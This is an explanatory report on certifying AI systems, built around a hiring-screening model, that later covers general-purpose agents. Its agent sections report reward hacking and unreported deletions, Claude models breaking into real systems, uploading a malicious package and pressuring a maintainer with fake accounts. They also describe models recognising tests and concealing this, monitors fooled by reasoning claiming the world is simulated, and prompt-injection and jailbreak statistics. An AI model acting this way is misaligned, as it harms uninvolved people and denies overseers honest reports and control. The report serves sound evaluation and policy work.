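An applicant whom the model would reject has reason to prefer a deferral, because a recruiter then reads the file. A paid CV service could look for wording that makes the model unsure. It could find such wording by trial and error if automatic rejections arrive within minutes and decisions on deferred files take days.

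The model normally defers 1,000 applications a day, and the company's recruiters can review 1,500. Suppose m of the 10,000 daily applications contain a trick that always causes a deferral, and the model defers a tenth of the rest. The queue then receives m + 0.1 × (10,000 − m) files:

| Manipulated applications | Deferred files | Files left unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 556 | 1,500 | 0 |
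| 1,000 | 1,900 | 400 |
| 2,222 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

In the last row, the attacker has raised deferrals to 30 per cent without turning any rejections into passes. Each component could still have passed its own test. The manipulation test counted rejections that became passes, and there were none. The failure test measured the queue at its usual 1,000 files, and the legal file described trained recruiters who could override the model.

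If the software rejects the 1,500 unread files, r falls to 0.5 and the company exceeds its limit of 80 wrongful rejections. Holding the files is safer, but after five days the backlog is 7,500. Once the attack stops, the recruiters can read only 500 extra files a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 15 working days, and some vacancies will have closed by then. To read all 3,000 files on the day they arrive, the recruiters would have to spend two and a half minutes on each instead of five.

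Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full workload. This is reasonable for a self-driving car, where the driver can take over completely, but the recruitment company would need about 110 full-time recruiters to read every application, which would remove most of the reason for using the model. The researchers also suggest a worst-case limit on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain, which is more practical for the company.

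The company can work out such a limit from its review capacity. Suppose its cap on applications per person and its search for shared wording keep manipulated applications below 1,000 a day. The model will defer about 900 of the others, which leaves room for 600 more, so the reviewers can keep up if the trick causes a deferral at most 60 per cent of the time. The auditors can test this by counting deferrals as well as passes when they run their attack recipes, and by adding recipes designed to cause deferrals. The company can also send all its decisions after the same delay, so that attackers can't tell which wording led to a review.

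The law also lets rejected applicants ask for human review, which adds files to the same queue. If 5 per cent of the 8,000 rejected applicants ask, recruiters get another 400 files, leaving only 100 places for an attacker to fill. If 10 per cent ask, the 800 extra files overflow the queue even without an attack.

### What robust training costs in accuracy

The obvious repair for a model that is too easily fooled in attack tests is adversarial training, but this usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts the early explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy can conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help to predict the right answer but are easy to change. The phrase "forklift certificate" in a CV could be such a feature,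 because it is informative when honest applicants use it but anyone can add it. A model that learned to ignore the phrase would resist keyword stuffing but assess honest applicants less accurately.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability is unavoidable. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argued that it may not be fundamental. Newer training methods and extra unlabelled data have also reduced it.

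Existing robust models still tend to be considerably less accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. Depending on the dataset and type of attack, the robust models' average accuracy on unaltered images was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary models have better designs. The average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact matches were counted. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

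These figures don't show whether a better method is possible, but an auditor has to judge the model that exists. A loss of 3.5 points would mean 350 more errors in 10,000 applications. If the screening model's errors rose from 500 to 850 a day and its wrongful rejections rose in proportion, from 100 to 170, about 124 would remain after deferral and review. Fixing the model's resistance to manipulation would therefore put the company over its limit of 80.

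### Robustness and fairness between groups

Adversarial training can also protect some classes of image more than others. Benz and colleagues showed in 2021 that a model's accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes, according to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026). Shah and colleagues tested 22 robust models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76 per cent of those trained on CIFAR-10. Models that were more robust overall also tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. Part of that link is arithmetic, because a model with no robustness at all has no gap.

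Differences between cats and cars say little about differences between men and women. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, come closer to the hiring case. Their models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. An attacker could alter six numerical fields, including age and working hours, and the models did not receive a person's sex as an input. These are the results for a small neural network under attack:

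| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial, with a fairness limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's. The last column shows the gap in how often the model correctly identified actual high earners.

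Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening the gap in positive predictions but barely reduced the existing gap, which fell from 18.6 to 18.3 points on unaltered data. In a simpler model, the gap among actual high earners rose from 12 to 17 points on unaltered data, although the results varied considerably between the three runs. This second gap matters more for a hiring system because it corresponds to suitable applicants whom the model rejects.

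The fairness limit roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, but it reversed the gap in how often the model correctly identified high earners, which now favoured women. Suppose, for example, that 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are high earners. A model that makes 200 positive predictions in each group has equal rates of positive predictions, but it can identify all 100 high-earning women and at most 200 of the 300 high-earning men.

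A tighter fairness limit reduced the gap in positive predictions to 2.9 points and balanced accuracy to 67.0 per cent. The company therefore has to decide which gap the law requires it to control and then measure both, rather than just ask for a "fair and robust" model. Stronger adversarial training might give different results, because the changes that Rivas and Frank used in training were at most a third as large as those in their strongest test.

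### Robustness and privacy

Robust models can reveal more about their training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that adversarial training makes it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The leak grew as models became more robust, and certified defences had the same problem.

Newer studies examine attacks that reconstruct the appearance of people in the training data. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) attacked face-recognition models using their weights, then used a separate classifier to identify the person in each reconstructed image. Several defences made reconstruction harder but also made the models easier to fool. A fall of 1 percentage point in successful reconstructions went with a fall of 0.31 to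 5.4 points in accuracy on inputs altered to fool the model, depending on the size of the alteration. When the researchers trained a model to use easily changed features, successful reconstructions dropped from 84 to 6.5 per cent.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) adapted the attack and found that some newer defences that had seemed to avoid this tradeoff lost much of their apparent privacy. Against one defence, the attack's success rate rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent after they changed how it searched for an image.

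Measured leakage also depends on which classifier judges the reconstructed images. For one robustly trained model, the usual classifier identified 43.0 per cent of the reconstructed faces, while a robustly trained classifier identified 90.1 per cent of the same images. With the adapted attacks and the robustly trained classifier, the link between robustness and leakage held fairly well for defences that had seemed to be exceptions.

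Both studies come from the same laboratory and involve faces and an attacker who has the model's weights, so they don't show how much a robust screening model would reveal about past applicants. But they give the auditors a good reason to repeat the privacy tests after adversarial training, using attacks that adapt to the model.

### When the law and the evidence conflict

Legal duties can limit the technical tests. The AI Act requires the company to keep its logs for at least six months, while the GDPR requires it to collect only the personal data it needs and keep that data no longer than necessary. If the company deletes old CVs promptly, the auditors can't use them to test a new attack recipe or find everyone a faulty model rejected, but keeping them all exposes more personal data to theft.

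As a workable compromise, the company can log each application's score, the model version and any deferral under a code, and keep full CVs only for a random sample, with a fixed deletion date. The coded logs are still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis and a deletion date for them too.

Openness can also help attackers. *Position* advises giving robustness certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because certificates can guide an attack. But the AI Act requires the company to tell employers how well the system performs and where it fails, and rejected applicants may be entitled to an explanation. The company can give employers the error rates and known weaknesses in confidence. An explanation to an applicant can give the main reasons for the decision without revealing the exact weight of each phrase.

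Some demands are impossible to meet, whatever the company spends. Rivas and Frank prove a formula that connects three measures of fairness. If the model recognises suitable men and women equally often, and wrongly passes unsuitable men and women equally often, then:

gap in pass rates = (share of men who are suitable − share of women who are suitable) × (rate for suitable applicants − rate for unsuitable applicants)

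Suppose 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women in the test data are labelled suitable, and the model passes 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 10 per cent of unsuitable ones. The pass rates for men and women then differ by 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. If a regulator demanded equal pass rates as well as equal error rates, only a model that can't tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones could comply. The company could still question whether the labels are correct, since past prejudice may explain part of the difference between 30 and 10 per cent.

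A company also can't obtain proof that a supplier's model contains no backdoor if it can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Such tests can't reveal a feature that never appears in the test data, and Shakhovska and colleagues show that their theorem on this limit also holds approximately for features that are very rare there. They suggest inspecting the model where auditors can examine its internals, for example at the supplier's premises or in a secure computing environment.

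Such a check requires access to the model's internals, but access doesn't guarantee success. The researchers' own search for a trigger in a language model failed. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against poisoning, which a company can take. Certifying that a model has no backdoors would go beyond what the law requires and what the evidence can support.

Data minimisation also protects people less than lawmakers might expect. Torp and colleagues trained models on images with more than 97 per cent of the pixels deleted, and reconstruction attacks still worked about as well. A company could therefore collect as little data as the rule requires and still have a model that exposes people.

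### Combining the evidence

The simplest way to combine the results is to require a separate pass for each component. Then a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another, and readers can see which requirement the system missed. But separate tests miss problems such as the overloaded queue, which appear only when an attack on one component strains another. The passes can also come from different versions of the system, for example if the company changed the deferral threshold between the attack test and the queue test.

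A weighted score is easier to publish but hides more. Suppose the screening system scores 98 out of 100 for robustness, 40 for failure behaviour and 95 for compliance. With equal weights, it averages 78 and passes if the threshold is 75, although its fallback doesn't work. The company could weaken the fallback further and recover the points by blocking a few more attacks. The scores also have no common unit, since a flipped decision, an unread file and a breach of the law are different kinds of failure.

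A structured safety argument sets out a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on and the evidence for each. For the screening system, the main claim might be that no more than 80 suitable applicants a day lose their chance, even during the attacks in the threat model. It would depend on these claims:

- The attack recipes turn fewer than 1 per cent of rejections into passes.
- They cause no more than 600 extra deferrals a day.
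- Recruiters can read 1,500 files a day and correct at least 45 per cent of the model's errors in them.
- The software holds unread files and never rejects them automatically.
- The limit of 80 is lawful, and so is the way errors fall on different groups.

Without the second claim, a reader could ask why the third assumes only 1,500 files, and so discover the overload before an attacker does. But the argument still depends on someone thinking to ask, and a long document can persuade readers even when it is wrong.

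In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes that software maintain such an argument. Each test result becomes a record of the property tested, the measure, its value, the evidence and the conditions, tied to one exact version of the model. Rules combine these records, so a claim can depend on others, and a claim about the data can change when it passes to the model. For example, "this dataset contains no personal information" becomes a measure of the model's resistance to attacks that look for memorised data. If a required result is missing or too low, the software blocks the release. In a case study, a prototype did this for a system that looks up documents before answering.

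That case study shows that software can enforce rules, but people still have to write the right ones. For instance, Zhao suggests that the robustness of two combined models could be the lower of their scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.6 together, and calls this rule conservative. But if the scores are the shares of inputs on which each model resists attack, the rule can overstate the robustness of a system that needs both models to work. The models can fail on different inputs, so both may resist on as few as 40 per cent of them.

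The auditors should require the screening system to pass each component separately, and add a structured argument that covers the links between the components. A careful reader would not also need an overall score.

### An order that exposes conflicts early

The order of the tests affects how much work the company has to repeat. If recruiters first spend 120 hours reading the random samples and the model then fails an attack test, adversarial training will produce a different model and they will have to read new samples. The automated attack tests need no recruiters, so they should come earlier:

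1. The company and the auditors settle the legal limits, the measure of fairness, the deletion dates and the number of files that recruiters can read. They check on paper that one system could meet all these requirements.
2. The auditors run the automated attacks on a trial version and count both passes and deferrals. Adaptive testers spend a few days looking for anything the recipes miss.
3. If the model needs adversarial training, the company does it now. It compares accuracy, the gaps between groups and privacy leaks before and after.
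4. The company freezes the model, the input filters and the deferral threshold as one version.
5. Recruiters read the random samples, and the auditors test the queue at its normal volume and at the highest volume that an attack could cause.
6. The adaptive testers attack the frozen system for longer, including its detector and its queue.
7. The auditors use all these results to judge whether the system meets the law.

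If the testers in step 6 find a weakness that requires a change to the model, the company returns to step 2 with the new version. If the company changes only the queue, for example by adding recruiters or a rule that holds unread files, it repeats only the queue tests and the attacks on the queue.

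## Certifying general-purpose models and agents

The screening model does one job on one kind of document, and all the tests so far depend on that. Suppose the company replaces it with an agent built on a general-purpose language model, which can also write software or summarise court files. The agent looks up applicants online, e-mails them questions, updates employers' records and chooses its own next step.

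Auditors could test the screening model on a random sample of real applications, but they can't randomly sample everything people might ask of a general-purpose model, because the possible requests have no boundary and the mix shifts whenever a new use becomes popular. They can set the agent any tasks they like and measure how often it fails, but they have no statistical grounds for extending that failure rate to other tasks.

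Attackers also have more ways to manipulate the agent. An applicant could manipulate the screening model only through a CV or a form. The agent also reads personal websites, e-mail replies and the output of other software, and an instruction planted in any of them may work. Certified robustness to small edits helps little when the attacker can write the whole text.

The agent's mistakes are also harder to undo. A wrong score does nothing until the software acts on it, so the company can hold the rejection e-mail for a day to allow for review. If an agent e-mails one applicant's medical details to another, the harm is done before any reviewer opens the file.

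### How often agents cheat

The broadest current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 for its own test results. One of its 17 benchmarks puts agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. Cheating, or reward hacking, includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary to finish the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

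OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often of the 20 models, in 62.8 per cent of runs, according to Faisal.

The recruitment company could use these figures to choose a model, but not as a failure rate on a certificate. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from real work. Even with a random sample, an agent that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios might still cheat in up to 11 per cent of all tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. Gray Swan repeats each test five times, which shows how consistently an agent behaves but doesn't add scenarios. The confidence intervals are already wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.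 Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other researchers have found very different rates of cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by five models in hacking exercises, and The Decoder reported the results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts at similar exercises. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied about 20,000 agents working in teams.

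| Source | Setting | How often agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios, 20 models | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |
| AISI | Hacking exercises, five models | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| Kouremetis | 23 hacking exercises, 22 models | 33.0%, or 8.5% under the strictest instructions |
| Vaid | Teams, before agents saw any teammate's work | 33% of agents |
| Vaid | Teams, after agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% of agents |

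The rates vary because the tasks, the pressure to pass and the definitions of cheating differ. The screening model's application domain would have determined which setting was relevant, but a general-purpose agent has no such domain. AISI also treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

Kouremetis shows that cheating can inflate an ordinary test score. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so auditors who looked only at passes would have overstated their success rate by more than half. Telling the models that cheating meant automatic failure reduced cheating but didn't stop it, and four models cheated more when given the instructions. Certifiers therefore shouldn't count an instruction in the prompt as a safeguard.

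Vaid found that the agents that copied an accepted cheat had rarely cheated when working alone. Catching the cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. If the recruitment company used one agent to search for candidates and another to write to them, testing and passing each agent separately would not show that the pair was safe.

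### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In these exercises, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

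In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Removing the package or stopping the run afterwards would not have undone the harm in either incident.

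Anthropic had found no sign of misconduct this severe in its audits before release. The company had never run an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When the company built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts. The audits had missed this behaviour because nobody had thought of the situation that brings it out, and running more of the old tests wouldn't have revealed it. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still behaved this way in roughly 30 per cent of attempts.

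The assessment also covers the fallbacks. Anthropic found that filters it ships with a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Auditors should therefore test such monitors on cases where the agent's reasoning is wrong but persuasive.

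AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anyone who certifies agents needs the same precaution, because the tests can harm uninvolved people.

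### When a model recognises the test

A certificate based on tests assumes that the model behaves the same way in use, but this assumption is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports on models that the institute tested before release. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

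The effect on a certificate depends on how differently the model behaves when it takes its work for a test:

measured failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u

Here q is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, a is its failure rate on those cases, and u is its failure rate when it treats the work as real. Suppose a is 0.1 per cent and u is 5 per cent. If the model recognises 80 per cent of the test cases, the auditors measure a failure rate of about 1.1 per cent. If it recognises 96 per cent, they measure 0.3 per cent, and the model has a 41 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. If it recognised none, that chance would be about one in 4.6 million. More test cases wouldn't help, because they would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to u.

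AISI's 96 per cent doesn't measure q, and auditors can't estimate q by counting how often a model mentions a test. A model can consider the possibility of a test without concluding that it is in one, and if it does so just as often during real work, it needn't behave differently there. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* has better evidence of recognition. It reports that the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

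There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when researchers added it. For newer models, the size of the effect is unclear. Anthropic judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed those choices. Evaluators need that estimate to correct the measured failure rate.

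The opposite error is also possible, because a model that mistakes real work for a test may behave worse. In the hacking incidents, the models justified attacks by claiming that their targets were simulated. Developers could use this possibility to dismiss bad results from any simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that harmful behaviour count as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

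Good results are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better or may be more aware of being tested, and only better training would justify more confidence in them.

Auditors with access to a model's internals have some remedies. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on a Llama model's internal states could separate test prompts from real ones. Auditors could use such a classifier to replace the test cases that look most artificial to the model. They could also weaken the model's awareness of being tested, as in the experiments Hobbhahn describes, and report the failure rate before and after. But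 Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test.

### What auditors can still establish

The company can recover part of a domain by narrowing the agent's job. A certificate would then name one version of the model, the tools it may use and the recruitment tasks it may carry out. For four weeks, the agent could draft its actions for staff to approve and carry out. The auditors could then sample real tasks, which would give the model fewer signs of a test. They should sample whole runs instead of single actions, since one early misunderstanding can spoil all the later actions in a run. As with rejected applications, 299 random runs without a harmful action would support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the share of runs that contain one.

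That limit is too loose for actions that nobody can undo. At 1,000 runs a day, it would allow up to ten harmful runs daily, and any of them might wipe an employer's records. Permissions offer stronger evidence, because if the software around the agent blocks every deletion, the claim that the agent can't delete records depends on ordinary code, which an assessor can trace to a requirement in the traditional way. Someone still has to test the barrier, since Anthropic's exercises had internet access when they weren't supposed to.

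The auditors can use records of past mishaps to decide which actions to block. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. A classifier labelled 17.2 per cent of them as involving destructive actions and 3.4 per cent as causing irreversible or critical harm. These shares aren't failure rates, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to write about a deleted database than about a session where nothing went wrong. The reports still help an auditor list failures that the developer didn't think of.

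Attack tests still provide evidence about manipulation, but their results should include the number of attempts. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8 per cent succeeded. On a benchmark for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, Faisal gives a success rate of 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that figure would correspond to a success rate of about 17 per cent per attempt. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to attack on this benchmark, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor therefore can't infer how well an agent resists attackers from how it behaves when nobody is attacking it.

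The auditors can also assume that an attacker has taken full control of the agent and list everything its permissions would allow. If the recruitment agent can read only one applicant's file at a time and can draft e-mails but not send them, the list is short. The list also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which auditors cannot establish by testing attacks. AIUC-1's caps on tools and transactions likewise limit what a hijacked agent can do.

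All of this applies to certifying an agent for one job. Auditors can report how the underlying model performs on named tests, but they have no basis for estimating its failure rate across everything users might do with it.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The legal component also depends on the agent's job. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The recruitment agent is high-risk, but the same agent sold as an office assistant might not be.

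The underlying model falls under separate rules, which legislators added late in the negotiations. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on a model the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

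A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties and includes extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Providers may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. None of this amounts to certification, because the provider evaluates its own model and no independent assessor has to issue a statement of conformity before release. The European Commission's AI Office can investigate and demand changes, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

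Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear limits when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is clear. If an instruction planted on a website made the recruitment agent reject everyone from one town, the model's developer could blame the company's tools and the company could blame the model. National authorities and the AI Office might also have to decide which of them should act. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's proxies for performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) poorly suited to agents, which can cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal even when every step is accurate.

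### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two leading developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

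Evaluators with inside access can collect evidence that outside tests can't provide. METR's separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. With such access, an evaluator can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. This comparison is necessary because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

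These evaluators still don't certify anything, because they haven't committed to passing or failing a model against requirements fixed beforehand. The developer also decides which evaluators get access and on what terms, whereas bank examiners have legal authority to inspect banks. Voluntary access can lapse, as it did when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

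### The American accord

In the United States, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

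The accord comes closer to certification than the embedded evaluators do, because it provides for common standards. But Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until those standards exist, an auditor can describe a company's practices but has no shared requirements to judge them against. Audits against these standards would also assess the organisation, much as ISO/IEC 42001 certification does, and a well-run company can still release a model that attacks strangers' computers.

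### Approval before release

A stricter system would forbid companies to release the most capable models, often called frontier models, until a regulator had approved them. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, bases such a system on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training used more than a set, very large amount of computation:

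1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
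4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may deploy it and the safety measures that must continue.

Unlike the other arrangements, this certification would have legal force. Salvador's main evidence that it can work is that American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. He also argues that a regulator could manage frontier AI because only a few companies can afford to train such models and they all follow much the same steps. Approval would require these companies to share what they know about their models and to protect the models from theft throughout development.

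His account of American drug regulation shows why he wouldn't leave the choice of tests to the maker. In 1937, a company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance and then sold it across the country. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

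Anthropic's incidents support Salvador's case for regulating before deployment. They happened in tests the company regularly runs before release, so a regulator who waited for a finished model would have acted too late. Salvador's first step would at least have let someone outside the company ask whether the test environment was sealed.

Salvador himself names five challenges, among them that a developer might use an unapproved model internally, which a regulator would struggle to notice. The amount of computation may be a poor guide to danger, so harmless models could be drawn into the process. Approval could also slow American innovation. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by early September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. A 180-day review, the time US drug regulators were given in 1962, would still have been under way for the first model when the second appeared.

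The other two, more fundamental challenges are writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. An aircraft has a known purpose and set limits of speed and altitude, and its regulators can draw on decades of accidents. Anthropic knew its models far better than a regulator would and still left out the situation in which Mythos 5 behaved worst. Because models can recognise tests, even a well-chosen experiment is doubtful. Salvador accepts that better evaluation techniques are urgent and that policymakers should start defining what makes a model ready for release.

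Some parts of his scheme don't depend on solving those problems. An inspector can already check whether a developer guards its model against theft, seals its test environments, limits its agents' permissions and logs what they do. A regulator could require these measures for approval now, and add requirements for a model's behaviour as researchers find tests that the model can't recognise.

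## Issuing the certificate and keeping it valid

Once the screening system has passed its tests, the auditors write the certificate. TÜV AUSTRIA describes its certificate as confirming the "robustness, safety and suitability" of an application for defined uses. An employer who relies on that certificate also needs to know which version passed, on which applications and against which attacks.

### A certificate for the screening system

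Suppose the company has improved its model since the earlier tests and version 4.2 passes. The certificate might read like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Object | Screening system 4.2: model, text extractor, hidden-text filter, cut-off and deferral threshold, each with a checksum |
| Application domain | English-language PDF applications for office jobs in the EU, drawn at random from 3 to 30 January 2028, one per person |
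| Wrongful rejections | Fewer than 1% of final rejections, both overall and among applicants with career breaks (95% confidence for the two claims together; no failures in two samples of 368) |
| Threat model | Applicants and CV services that see only the system's decisions and insert hidden text |
| Attack results | Fewer than 1% of rejected applications would pass in any of 50 variants (95% confidence; no failures in 299 applications). Testers with the weights found no other successful attack in ten working days |
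| Fallback | Recruiters can read 1,500 files a day and correct at least 45% of the model's errors in them. The software holds unread files |
| Conditions | The company limits applications per person and searches for shared wording |
| Legal basis | The auditors found that the system met Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act as in force on 1 March 2028. The certificate is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity |
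| Exclusions | Poisoned training data, hidden triggers, other kinds of attack, other jobs, and employers' decisions about applicants who pass |
| Validity | 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2031, subject to a yearly audit and notice of every change |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so an auditor can confirm that the company is still running the certified version.

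### What a reader can conclude

The certificate allows for up to 80 wrongful rejections among 8,000 a day, even though the auditors found none in their samples. A rejected applicant therefore can't conclude that their own rejection was right, and still has reason to ask for a human review.

The risk of at least one false pass among the three claims could reach 10 per cent, so the 95 per cent figures don't give 95 per cent confidence in the whole certificate. The two claims about wrongful rejections share a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, and the attack claim adds another 5 per cent.

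The company could truthfully advertise that its system resisted 50 variants of hidden text, but claiming that it "resists manipulation" would go beyond the evidence. An employer who sets a different cut-off is using a system that nobody has tested. The legal entry records the auditors' opinion, and an authority may disagree with it.

### What ends or weakens a certificate

The statistical results apply only to the exact model that the auditors tested, as Schweighofer and colleagues stress. Retraining changes the model's weights, so those results lapse even if the rest of the system stays the same. Other changes affect only part of the evidence:

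| Change | Robustness to manipulation | Failure behaviour | Regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent applications | Repeat the attack recipes | Draw new samples; recheck the deferral threshold | Compare with the change plan; update the technical file |
| New language model from a supplier | Repeat everything, including adaptive attacks | Repeat everything | Obtain new supplier documents; probably reassess |
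| Different cut-off | Repeat the attack recipes | Draw new samples; retest the queue | Check error rates for each group |
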